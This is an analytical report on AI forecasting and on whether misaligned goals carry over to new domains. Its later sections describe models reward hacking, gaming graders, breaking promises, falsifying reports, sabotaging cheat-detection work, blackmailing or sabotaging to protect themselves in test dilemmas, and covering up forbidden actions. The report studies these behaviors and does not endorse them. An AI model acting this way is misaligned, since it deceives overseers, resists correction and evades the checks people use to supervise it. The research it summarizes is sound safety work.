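Two months later, Goldfeder, LeCun and two coauthors proposed replacing AGI as the field's goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which they define as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. They reject most definitions of AGI, some as infeasible because they require strong performance on too many tasks, and others as inconsistent because they call human abilities general.

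Their case for specialists is mostly about limited resources. If a fixed amount of energy is divided among ever more tasks, the share for each approaches zero. Training a network on several tasks at once can also make it worse at each of them (negative transfer). Their best example of specialization is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein structures by concentrating on that one problem. They expect an AI that folds both proteins and laundry to do worse than a specialist at either task.

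The argument about energy is correct for infinitely many tasks, but an economy has only a few thousand occupations. Whether covering them all takes much energy depends on how much they have in common, and Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on related tasks together can help. They also cite models that send each query to a specialized subset of their parameters as evidence that specialization works better. That may be a fair account of how such models operate, but all the specialized subsets are released together in one model, so a forecaster can treat their capabilities as arriving at the same time.

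They also argue that language models are brittle over long tasks because errors accumulate. If each token had a 1 percent chance of being wrong and the model could not correct its errors, a 1,000-token answer would be free of errors about 0.004 percent of the time. Models now complete software tasks that take people many hours, so they evidently recover from most of their mistakes.

Superhuman adaptable intelligence is in one respect a more demanding goal than AGI, since the system must be able to surpass people at everything they can do. How soon its effects would spread depends on how fast it adapts. If a system could learn any profession in a month, copies of it could learn 500 professions in the same month. If each profession took ten years of specially collected data, learning all 500 would take at least ten years, even if someone paid to collect all the data at once. Speed of adaptation,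 the measure LeCun prefers, is therefore useful to forecasters whether or not they accept his view that human intelligence isn't general.

### What it costs to find a prior

The best-known attempt to answer this question with a date is Cotra's 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines*. The report used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, or AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Cotra used six hypotheses, which people came to call biological anchors.

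The lifetime anchor counts only the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. A brain that does 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10^24 operations. The evolution anchor counts the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10^41 operations by Cotra's median estimate. The other four anchors mostly lie between these two.

The two extremes, the lifetime and evolution anchors, differ by a factor of 10^17, or about 56 doublings. The difference is essentially the computation assumed necessary to find the prior. The lifetime anchor includes no computation for producing what a newborn brings into the world, while the evolution anchor includes repeating the search that produced it. If the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grows 3.6-fold a year, training runs will take about 31 years to get from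 the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor. At 10.7-fold a year, they will take about 17.

Cotra combined her anchors into a forecast centered on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains why this now looks about twenty years too late. She and Tom Davidson, who later extended her model, expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but the measured rate was 10.7-fold. They predicted spending and chip prices quite well. Most of the error came from algorithms, whose efficiency improved by about 200 percent a year instead of the predicted 30 percent. Cotra had based the 30 percent figure mainly on one study of image recognition and said she had spent the least time on it. With the measured rates, Davidson's version of the model gives 2030.

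GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020. At the 3.6-fold annual growth in physical computation that Epoch measured, training runs passed the lifetime anchor within two years, but the systems they produced were not general intelligence by most people's standards. A lifetime's worth of computation was therefore not enough to make up for the lack of an evolved prior. If we also count better algorithms, six years of growth at 10.7-fold a year brings a 2026 training run to the equivalent of roughly 10^29 operations in 2020. That is still about a trillion times less than the evolution anchor, so language models reached their current abilities without anything like a repetition of evolution.

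Human text is probably a large part of the explanation. It contains much of what people learned over thousands of years, written by brains that evolution had already shaped, so a network trained on it can learn the results without repeating the search that produced them. This supports the third forecast. It also suggests that training on text will help less with skills that text records poorly, such as catching a falling cup.

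Forecasts made since 2020 have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected too little from the previous 18 months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concluded that her own January forecast for software was too low within two months of making it. But all three forecasts predict fast progress in software, so these misses are evidence about dates and provide little evidence about where capability comes from.

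### Are the slower fields behind, or falling further behind?

To tell the forecasts apart, one has to compare fields. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The chance of success on a task falls as the task gets longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β × d))

Here d is the number of doublings by which the task exceeds the horizon, and β measures how strongly length affects difficulty. On METR's software tasks, β was about 0.6. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 14 percent of eight-hour tasks, and it would reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less.

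METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares time horizons across nine benchmarks. On science questions, contest mathematics and software, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but doubling about as fast.

A hundredfold gap is weaker evidence for the fitted-prior view than it sounds, because a factor of 40 to 100 is only five to seven doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling. If both fields keep the same pace, the gap stays constant and the lagging field reaches each level about two years after the leading one. Part of this gap may also have come from inaccurate mouse clicks, which the paper introducing one of the computer-use benchmarks identified as the cause of 75 percent of the failures it examined.

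A difference in growth rates is more serious than a difference in level because the slower field falls further behind every year. The time between failures of Tesla's self-driving software was doubling only about every 20 months, compared with every three months for the time horizon in contest mathematics. At those rates, the mathematics horizon would grow 256-fold in two years and the driving measure little more than twofold. We would expect a widening gap like this if each field needs separate training.

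Driving is an awkward test, however. Tesla's software is specialized and runs on a computer in the car, so we can't infer from its slow progress how well a large general model would learn to drive. If anything, it shows that specializing in one field doesn't guarantee fast progress there. A car must also go a very long time between failures, while the other horizons require only a 50% success rate.

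METR's estimates are rough even in its best-studied field. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gave a software horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Some fields don't fit the formula at all. Questions about long videos were hardly more difficult than questions about short ones, so a horizon would mean little there. The nine benchmarks also leave out most of the economy. METR noted that the most common well-paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, whose main skills hardly appear in the benchmarks. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

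### Work that no program can grade

Benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. If models' performance comes mostly from fitted priors rather than general search, they should do much worse on tasks that nobody can score automatically.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply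 to such judgment tasks because a program can't check whether a research idea is good.

So there is a lag here too, but one round of such tests can't show whether it is constant. Counting useful designs can also hide progress, because the count stays at zero while the designs improve from useless to nearly useful.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths that benchmark trends imply for 80 percent success with what OpenAI and Google report for their own work. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do on real research tasks.

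This correction is important for estimates of current abilities, but it shifts forecast dates by only about 20 months, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at four months each. Naam's stronger argument is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the benchmark trends. Four months is a short period for this comparison, but if the gap keeps growing, real work resembles Tesla's driving more than it resembles computer use.

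Some of the gap comes from context. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a model to a new hire or an outside contractor, who lacks an experienced employee's background knowledge. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do what such an employee does in a day. This knowledge is a prior specific to one company, and pretraining can't supply it if nobody has published it.

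### Robots and the missing text

A broad prior from text should help least with physical skills. Priors offer a natural explanation for Moravec's paradox, the observation that much of what is hard for people is easy for computers, and the reverse. Evolution shaped movement and perception over hundreds of millions of years, and people rarely write down how they do either because they don't know.

Robots also collect experience more slowly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days during its first training run. One robot practicing a one-minute task without a break would need more than nine years to make as many attempts. A thousand robots could do it in three and a half days if none broke and nobody had to reset the task between attempts. The obstacle is therefore mainly cost, and an accurate simulator could remove much of it.

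Slow progress in robotics is weak evidence against general search, since expensive hardware and slow practice would delay a general problem solver too. A better test would be how much practice a robot needs when a large language model controls it. If a model trained mostly on text could learn a new physical job from a few hours of practice, much of what it had learned elsewhere would have to be useful for physical work. If it needed millions of attempts for every new job, the forecast that each field needs separate training would be right about physical work, even if it was wrong about law.

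### Why one index can't show generality

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Composite scores of this type usually rely on item response theory, which test designers developed for human exams. Each model gets one number for ability, each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, and the expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The method works well when models that are good at one benchmark tend to be good at the others. This correlation doesn't necessarily mean that all the benchmarks measure one general ability, like the common factor that psychologists find in human test scores.

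The correlation could instead come from developers spending more on several fields at once. Suppose training a model in mathematics never improves its legal reasoning, and training it in law never improves its mathematics. If a developer spends more on both every year and releases six models, each scoring 10 points higher than the last in both fields, the two sets of scores will still correlate perfectly.

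A single number also doesn't show how uneven a model's abilities are. A model that scores 80 percent on each of two equally difficult benchmarks can get about the same rating as one that scores 95 on the first and 50 on the second. And an index can include only fields that have benchmarks, mostly ones where answers are easy to check. A rising index is compatible with all three forecasts.

Experiments can separate these explanations. Researchers can train a model further in one field and test it in others, as in the Guru study, or leave a field out of training. If they can't run such experiments, they can measure how much each model's scores in different fields differ from what its overall ability predicts. If these differences shrink as models improve, the weaker fields are catching up.

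### Forecasts that leave out the body

In October 2026 Hassabis said he expected AGI within two to three years, down from three to five earlier that year, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'*. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with him, distinguishes minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after it.

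If minimal AGI came in 2028, Legg's full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis's definition is closer to full AGI, but his dates are 2028 or 2029, so the two disagree more than it appears from the headlines. Both definitions cover only cognition, so neither forecast depends on progress in robotics. Their dates are equally compatible with general search and with a broad prior learned from text. They are hard to reconcile only with the view that AI needs separate training for each field, unless developers train it in nearly all of them by the end of the decade.

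### Physics up to 1911

Hassabis has also proposed a test that could distinguish a broad prior from something more general. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes an earlier version in which the training data stops at 1901 and the system must come up with what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity.

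The cutoff makes the test useful because today's text includes thousands of explanations of general relativity, and a model trained on it already has the answer in its prior. With a 1911 cutoff, the prior can contain only the theory's parts, many of which existed by then. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, Minkowski had combined space and time, and Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Einstein still needed four more years, and help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, to complete the theory.

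In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a language model would fail to come up with Einstein's theory of gravity on its own. He separates three kinds of inference. Induction finds a rule in many observations, deduction works out what a rule implies, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Einstein had very few observations that required a new theory of gravity, so in Zahavy's view induction could not have produced it. A model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly deduce the rest, but Zahavy thinks language models are structurally incapable of arriving at those assumptions. He suggests that world models grounded in physical simulation might provide this ability.

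The word "structurally" overstates the evidence. In this report's terms, abduction is search over premises, guided by a prior about what a good theory looks like, and no one has proved that a language model can't do it. If Moshkovitz is right that OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture uses a completely new construction, a model has already found something of this kind in mathematics. But people had already stated the conjecture, and a program could check the proof. Theories in physics are harder to check. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that, over ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped produce both a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity. A computer has verified the proof, but no computer can verify that nature follows the framework. The article adds that human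 researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

Choosing which question to work on also matters a lot in the 1911 test. If a physicist of that year had a thousand equally promising questions, prompting the model for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity gives it 10 bits of information that Einstein had to find for himself. A judge who knows general relativity and picks the right theory out of a million attempts gives it up to 20 more. A fair version would let the model choose among its own theories, using only evidence available at the time. Astronomers already had such evidence in 1911. They had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for exactly that difference.

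Failure would be hard to interpret because far less text survives from before 1911 than exists today. A model trained on it would have a poorer prior in every respect, including its grasp of ordinary reasoning, and might fail for that reason alone. Success would be strong evidence that a model can go well beyond its training data in physics, but it would not show the same for law or nursing. A defender of the fitted-prior view could also reply that the physics of 1911 already contained most of what was needed. That reply would be much harder to maintain if models also passed the test with other discoveries in chemistry, biology and economics.

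## Does a misaligned goal keep its power in a new domain?

A misaligned goal can keep its power in a new domain if the agent's knowledge fits that domain and is useful for goals other than the one training rewarded. This has happened within a single video game and, more recently, in language models doing programming tasks. No published experiment seems to show a model mastering a truly unfamiliar domain to pursue a misaligned goal it already had.

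Suppose a company trains an agent to plan parcel deliveries and rewards it each time the database lists a parcel as delivered. The company wants the parcels to arrive, but the agent learns to aim for the database entries. The company then gives it the job of assigning hospital beds, where the database lists patients as discharged. The misaligned goal keeps its full power only if the agent still aims for database entries, can plan well in a hospital, and can use that planning to get false discharges into the database rather than only to move patients through the wards.

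The view that capability comes from fitted priors is relevant to whether the agent is competent in the hospital and whether it can use that competence for the wrong goal, but it doesn't settle whether the goal appears there. An agent might clumsily fill the database with false discharges even if it knows nothing about hospitals, or leave the database alone even if it knows them well.

### Skill that serves only one goal

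Millidge's *Orthogonality is Expensive* gives the main reassuring argument. The orthogonality thesis holds that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Many trained agents don't have the separate world model, goal and planner that people often picture in such an AI, which would let someone swap the goal and leave the rest intact. Model-free reinforcement learning trains an agent without a world model to plan with, and the resulting policy has the reward mixed into it. A policy that is perfect for one reward can do very badly under another.

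When the goal never changes, a policy that stores actions needs much less memory and computation than planning with a map. Suppose a town has 10,000 junctions on a grid, joined by about 20,000 stretches of road. For trips to one depot, an agent can store which of four roads to take at each junction, which takes 2 bits per junction, or 20,000 bits. A map that records the travel time on each stretch, at 10 bits apiece, takes 200,000 bits, and the agent must also search it before every trip. But storing directions to all 10,000 junctions would take 200 million bits, a thousand times as much as the map. The map takes less memory once the agent has more than ten destinations.

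An agent that has only directions to the depot can't find its way anywhere else, even if it acquires a new goal, but an agent with a map can reach the bank or its operator's home as easily as the depot. Millidge sees full orthogonality as one end of a trade-off between generality and efficiency, and different designs fall at different points along it.

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, leads to a similar expectation. On this theory, training gives an agent many separate drives, called shards, rather than one overall goal. Each shard becomes active in situations like the ones where it earned reward. A drive to make software tests pass would come with habits for editing code, which would be of little use on a hospital ward.

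This reasoning works well for agents with narrow training. Its weakness is that developers now pay for orthogonality on purpose. A language model takes its goal from the prompt, and customers give it a different one in every conversation, so training has to produce skills that serve thousands of goals. (Such an agent must also contain a world model if the theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to it.)

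### Heuristics that serve any destination

Wentworth argues that heuristics should depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. One of his two reasons is that all the problems in an environment share its constraints. Physics, law, money and time limit every plan, and the same few constraints are usually the tightest. For a busy person, for example, finding a free slot first helps with meetings, workouts, vacations and shopping alike.

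The other reason is that distant parts of the world mostly affect each other through a few summary quantities, because noise wipes out the details. A strike at a foreign mine might affect a car factory only through the price of steel. Predicting that price is useful to the factory's owner, a speculator and a saboteur alike.

In route planning, straight-line distance is a good guide between nearly any two towns. A driver who learned to use it on visits to relatives could use it equally well to flee the police. It works badly for both trips near a river with only one bridge. Wentworth notes that it is no help in moderating an online debate. So if he is right, an agent can pursue a misaligned goal with its full competence wherever the prior fits, but with very little competence where it doesn't.

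The size of the effect depends on how much of the prior is specific to the goal. In the earlier 40-bit example, a well-fitting prior supplied 30 bits and left about a thousand tries. If 28 of those 30 bits describe the environment and 2 are specific to the goal, a different goal of equal difficulty takes about 4,000 tries. If only 2 bits describe the environment, it takes about 275 billion. Wentworth expects something like the first split, but the reassuring argument holds only if the split is more like the second.

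A misaligned goal can also require avoiding detection, which the training problems never did. The fleeing driver has to avoid cameras, but he never learned where they are when he drove to visit relatives. A model trained only to finish tasks quickly would have a similar gap. But pretraining may fill much of it, because people have written a great deal about fraud, spying and office politics.

Wentworth also sees an opportunity in a search process that accepts any goal. Such a process would make a wrong goal powerful, but it could also make that goal easier to replace, because developers might be able to find where it goes in and supply a better one.

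### The agent that ran past the coin

In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skillfully.

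The agent's skill carried over to the new levels and served an aim its developers did not intend. But these were new levels of a familiar game, and "run right" may have been a habit rather than a goal. Once someone notices the fault, it is also easy to correct by varying the coin's position during training, so that running right stops earning the reward.

### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

Language models can learn a bad tendency in one field and show it in others, which is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples were changed so that the user asked for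 insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. The model had apparently learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as about code.

Later in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues studied why a narrow dataset produces such a broad trait. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, trying to make one that gave bad advice only about medicine. Mixing in good advice on other subjects was not enough, so they had to penalize the model directly for changing its behavior outside medicine. The narrow version also needed larger parameter changes to fit the data as well as the broad one, and small random disturbances damaged it more. "Give bad advice" seems to be a simpler rule for a network than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else", so a training process that is biased toward simple solutions tends to produce the broad rule.

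A November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues examined cheating on programming tasks, a fault that can arise in ordinary training. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning in some of Anthropic's real training environments where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When it worked on code for a project to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the project about 12 percent of the time.

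Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, reduces this spread. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) attribute the benefit to a smaller gap between what developers intend and what they reward. They add that the method is only a partial remedy, since it can still lead to undesirable behavior in other settings.

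These studies show that a bad tendency can spread far beyond the training data. They provide much less evidence about power, because giving a hostile answer to a question takes no skill. Sabotage does take skill, but the model was already good at programming and had also learned to cheat on programming tasks.

### Aiming for whatever the grader rewards

A model can cheat without aiming for reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines reward hacking as unintended behavior that earns a high reward, and reward-seeking as reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. An agent that went in circles in a boat-racing game to collect points was reward hacking, although it had no concept of reward. A model that could fake its test results but decides not to because a grader would probably catch it is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

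A reward-seeker and a well-aligned model act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts describing a grader that prefers single quotes in code and users who prefer double quotes. A second copy got the same kind of documents with the preferences reversed. They then measured

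gap = logit(rate of single quotes if the grader prefers them) − logit(rate if the grader prefers double quotes)

where logit(r) = ln(r ÷ (1 − r)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents had to give the grader and another authority conflicting preferences. In preliminary tests, they described only one authority's preference, and models assumed that other authorities shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

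The most worrying result comes from a test of honesty in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then keep the promise or break it to complete a programming task. Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In each case, the documents described the company's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

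| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before reading any documents, so its new belief that the grader rewards finishing did not make it less honest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty made it far more honest, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task done at any cost. In a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the grader's supposed preference again affected the early version little but the late version a lot.

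The o3 versions also sided more with the grader on coding style as training went on, averaged over 14 tests. Their choices changed much less when other authorities conflicted, such as users and European law, so the models had not simply become more responsive to every authority. Training on tasks where a model could cheat had a similar effect. On short Python tasks, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its style toward the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and a version trained this way shifted by 86. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, which suggests a broader tendency to satisfy the grader.

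The reassuring argument is of little help with this goal because it depends on skills being useless for anything except what training rewarded, and reward is exactly what a reward-seeker pursues. The goal also adapts to new domains without further learning, since "do what the grader rewards" refers to whatever grader is present. In the hospital, that might be a manager's weekly report. Where nothing resembles a grader, the goal has no clear content, and Højmark and colleagues expect the model's behavior to lose its connection to what developers intend, though they did not test such a case.

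The study's o3 results come from one training run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and uncertain on the other two. Fine-tuning on the documents could also have changed more than the models' beliefs about graders.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have taken hold, which Højmark and colleagues say is hard to rule out when the method finds nothing in a new model. The failure does suggest that reward-seeking isn't an automatic result of training with a checker.

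### Why varied training may spread it

Training can spread a trait that the reward never mentions. Biologists describe the process with the Price equation, which in its simplest form is

change in a trait's share = covariance of the trait with success ÷ average success

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20 percent of its attempts and succeeds in 60 percent of those, compared with 50 percent of the rest. The average success rate is 52 percent, and the covariance between thinking about the grader and succeeding is 0.016. If training makes attempts more common in proportion to their success, the share of attempts in which the model thinks about its grader grows by 0.016/0.52, or about 3 percentage points, in the first round. It reaches about 61 percent after ten rounds and about 91 percent after twenty. This assumes that the advantage lasts, but it would disappear if the model learned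 to succeed equally well without thinking about the grader.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates the effect with a simple simulated policy that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. Traits that happened to correlate positively with quality became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer. The study then tests whether the Price equation also tracks traits in small language models.

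*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

Suppose a model gets 10,000 practice attempts, spread evenly over several environments. A trick that works in one environment improves only with practice there. A general strategy, such as working out what the grader checks, also improves with practice in the other environments, though each attempt there helps only a tenth as much.

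| Environments | Effective practice for a specific trick | Effective practice for the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,090 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,009 |

With a thousand environments, the general strategy gets about a hundred times as much practice as any specific trick. If nothing carried over between environments, the general strategy would have no advantage. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a toy model of reward-seeking, also includes transfer between environments in its equations. In its model, both reward-seeking and ordinary reasoning can eventually reach perfect performance, so the outcome depends on which improves faster. A comment on the post suggests that reward-seeking might improve faster because thinking about reward could lead a model to try effective strategies it would otherwise miss.

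Hubinger and colleagues used nearly the same reasoning to conclude that they should expect search from varied training. The variety that makes a model competent in many fields could therefore also give it an aim that works in all of them. But doing what the user intends is also a general strategy and gains from variety in the same way, so variety alone doesn't favor reward-seeking. Reward-seeking gets its advantage from environments where the grader rewards something the user didn't want, or where thinking about the grader makes success more likely.

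Reward-seeking would also be harder to correct than the fault in CoinRun. Moving the coin separates "run right" from "get the coin", but no new environment can make a successful reward-seeker lose reward. Developers would have to make the grader more reliably reward what they intend.

### Can good aims carry over too?

Anthropic's experiments on older Claude models show that good tendencies can carry over to very different situations, although the most obvious training method was poor at achieving this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model with access to tools could protect itself or its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of them on average.

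The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, which reduced the rate only to 15 percent. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1 percent. Training on conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice worked equally well with only 3 million tokens, one twenty-eighth as much data. This result depended on the quality of the advice. Without the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19 percent.

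The advice data also improved the model's results on a broader set of automated audits, while training on dilemmas like those in the test did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehavior came mainly from pretraining. Nearly all of Claude's earlier safety training consisted of conversations without tools, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on its pretraining prior for how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. Two results support this explanation. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, and training it on invented stories about well-behaved AIs improved its behavior, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment, a larger set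 of such stories, combined with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

Priors do affect which goal appears, but these priors are expectations about how an AI character behaves, separate from knowledge of how to get things done. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values if they are first trained on different documents about the values they are supposed to have. The same examples of good behavior fit more than one set of values, and the earlier documents influence which set the model learns.

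*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, is less optimistic. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and found a few that worked unusually well, and their most direct method was among those that generalized poorly. They also measured success mainly on a few kinds of fictional dilemma, which are a small part of what Claude does.

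Training on 6,000 examples of bad code can corrupt a model broadly, while 10,000 examples of good conduct hardly improve it, possibly because bad behavior is more informative. Suppose a model initially puts the probability that it is playing a decent assistant at 99 percent. If a decent assistant would secretly write insecure code once in a thousand times and a malicious one half the time, a single example raises the odds of malice by a factor of 500, from 1 to 99 to about 5 to 1. A decent assistant would almost certainly refuse to blackmail someone, but a malicious one might also refuse half the time, so a refusal only doubles the odds of decency. Further refusals in similar scenes might also teach the model only how to act in those scenes. If this account is right, explanations work better than bare refusals because they reveal more about the character giving them. Nobody seems to have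 tested whether models learn this way.

### Which combinations have researchers seen?

The evidence covers some combinations of goal and competence much better than others.

| What carries over | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong aim, with skill that serves it, in new versions of the same task | CoinRun | Observed |
| A wrong aim, with skill that serves it, in a different task in a well-trained field | Broken promises by the late o3 version, sabotage after reward hacking | Observed, mostly in short tests |
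| Competence, with the good aim that developers intended | Claude in fictional dilemmas after training on advice | Observed, but unreliable |
| Expressions of a wrong aim, with little sign of skill in pursuing it | Hostile answers after training on insecure code | Observed |
| A wrong aim, with skill that the agent acquires in an unfamiliar field to pursue it | None | Conjecture |

If the strong form of the fitted-prior view is correct, the last combination should be rare, and misaligned goals will be powerful mainly in fields that developers have trained for. Such goals could still be dangerous, because those fields include programming and computer security, and an AI would need skill in both to interfere with the systems that supervise it. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have already used cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions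 they weren't allowed to take.

Reward-seeking has appeared in more than one kind of task, and GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people need, but the two have not been tested together. Astra was learning in order to win the games, as intended. A sharp left turn, in which capabilities suddenly carry over to new fields but good aims do not, would require a model to learn equally well while pursuing an aim nobody gave it.

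Researchers could test this by having the ordinary and reward-hacking versions of gpt-oss-120b play unfamiliar games with a scoring flaw that a player could exploit only after working out the rules. The two versions would first have to learn the rules equally well when the scoring had no flaw. If the reward-hacking version then exploited the flaw much more often, its goal would have carried over to a new environment and directed what it learned there. If it instead tried cheats it knew from programming, such as looking for a test file to edit, its goal would have carried over, but it would be pursuing that goal only with old skills.

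## What does this imply for claims of fast capability gains?

AI could improve very quickly even if its ability comes mostly from fitted priors, because the priors themselves can improve quickly. Adding runtime search without changing the prior gives only slow gains. By late 2026, several measures of progress on checkable tasks had sped up, most of them by a factor of two or less, and AI had probably contributed. It isn't yet clear whether this speed-up will cause further speed-ups, and the measurements provide little evidence about work that needs physical experiments or human judgment.

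### Ten times the computation, 3.3 bits

If an agent draws whole solutions from a fixed prior and tests each one, every doubling of the number of tries adds one bit of search.

| Increase in computation | Additional bits |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 |
| 1,000 times | 10 |
| 1 million times | 20 |
| 1 billion times | 30 |

If the agent's computing budget doubled every six months, it would gain 2 bits a year, so it would need 15 years to gain the 30 bits that a well-fitting prior supplied in the 40-bit planning example. Feedback on partial solutions can make a search far more efficient, but only if the problem provides that feedback.

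The gains can compound if developers train the results of search back into the prior, as they did with AlphaGo Zero. Suppose a problem lies 40 bits beyond what the prior supplies, so that blind sampling takes about 1.1 trillion tries. Easier problems of the same kind lie 10, 20 and 30 bits away. The agent first practices on the easiest ones, which take about 1,000 tries each. Suppose training on those solutions brings all the harder problems 10 bits closer. The second group then also takes about 1,000 tries per problem, and after three such rounds, so does the original problem. With a million practice problems in each round, the total is about 3 billion tries, less than one three-hundredth of the blind search. The improved prior also helps with every other problem of that kind.

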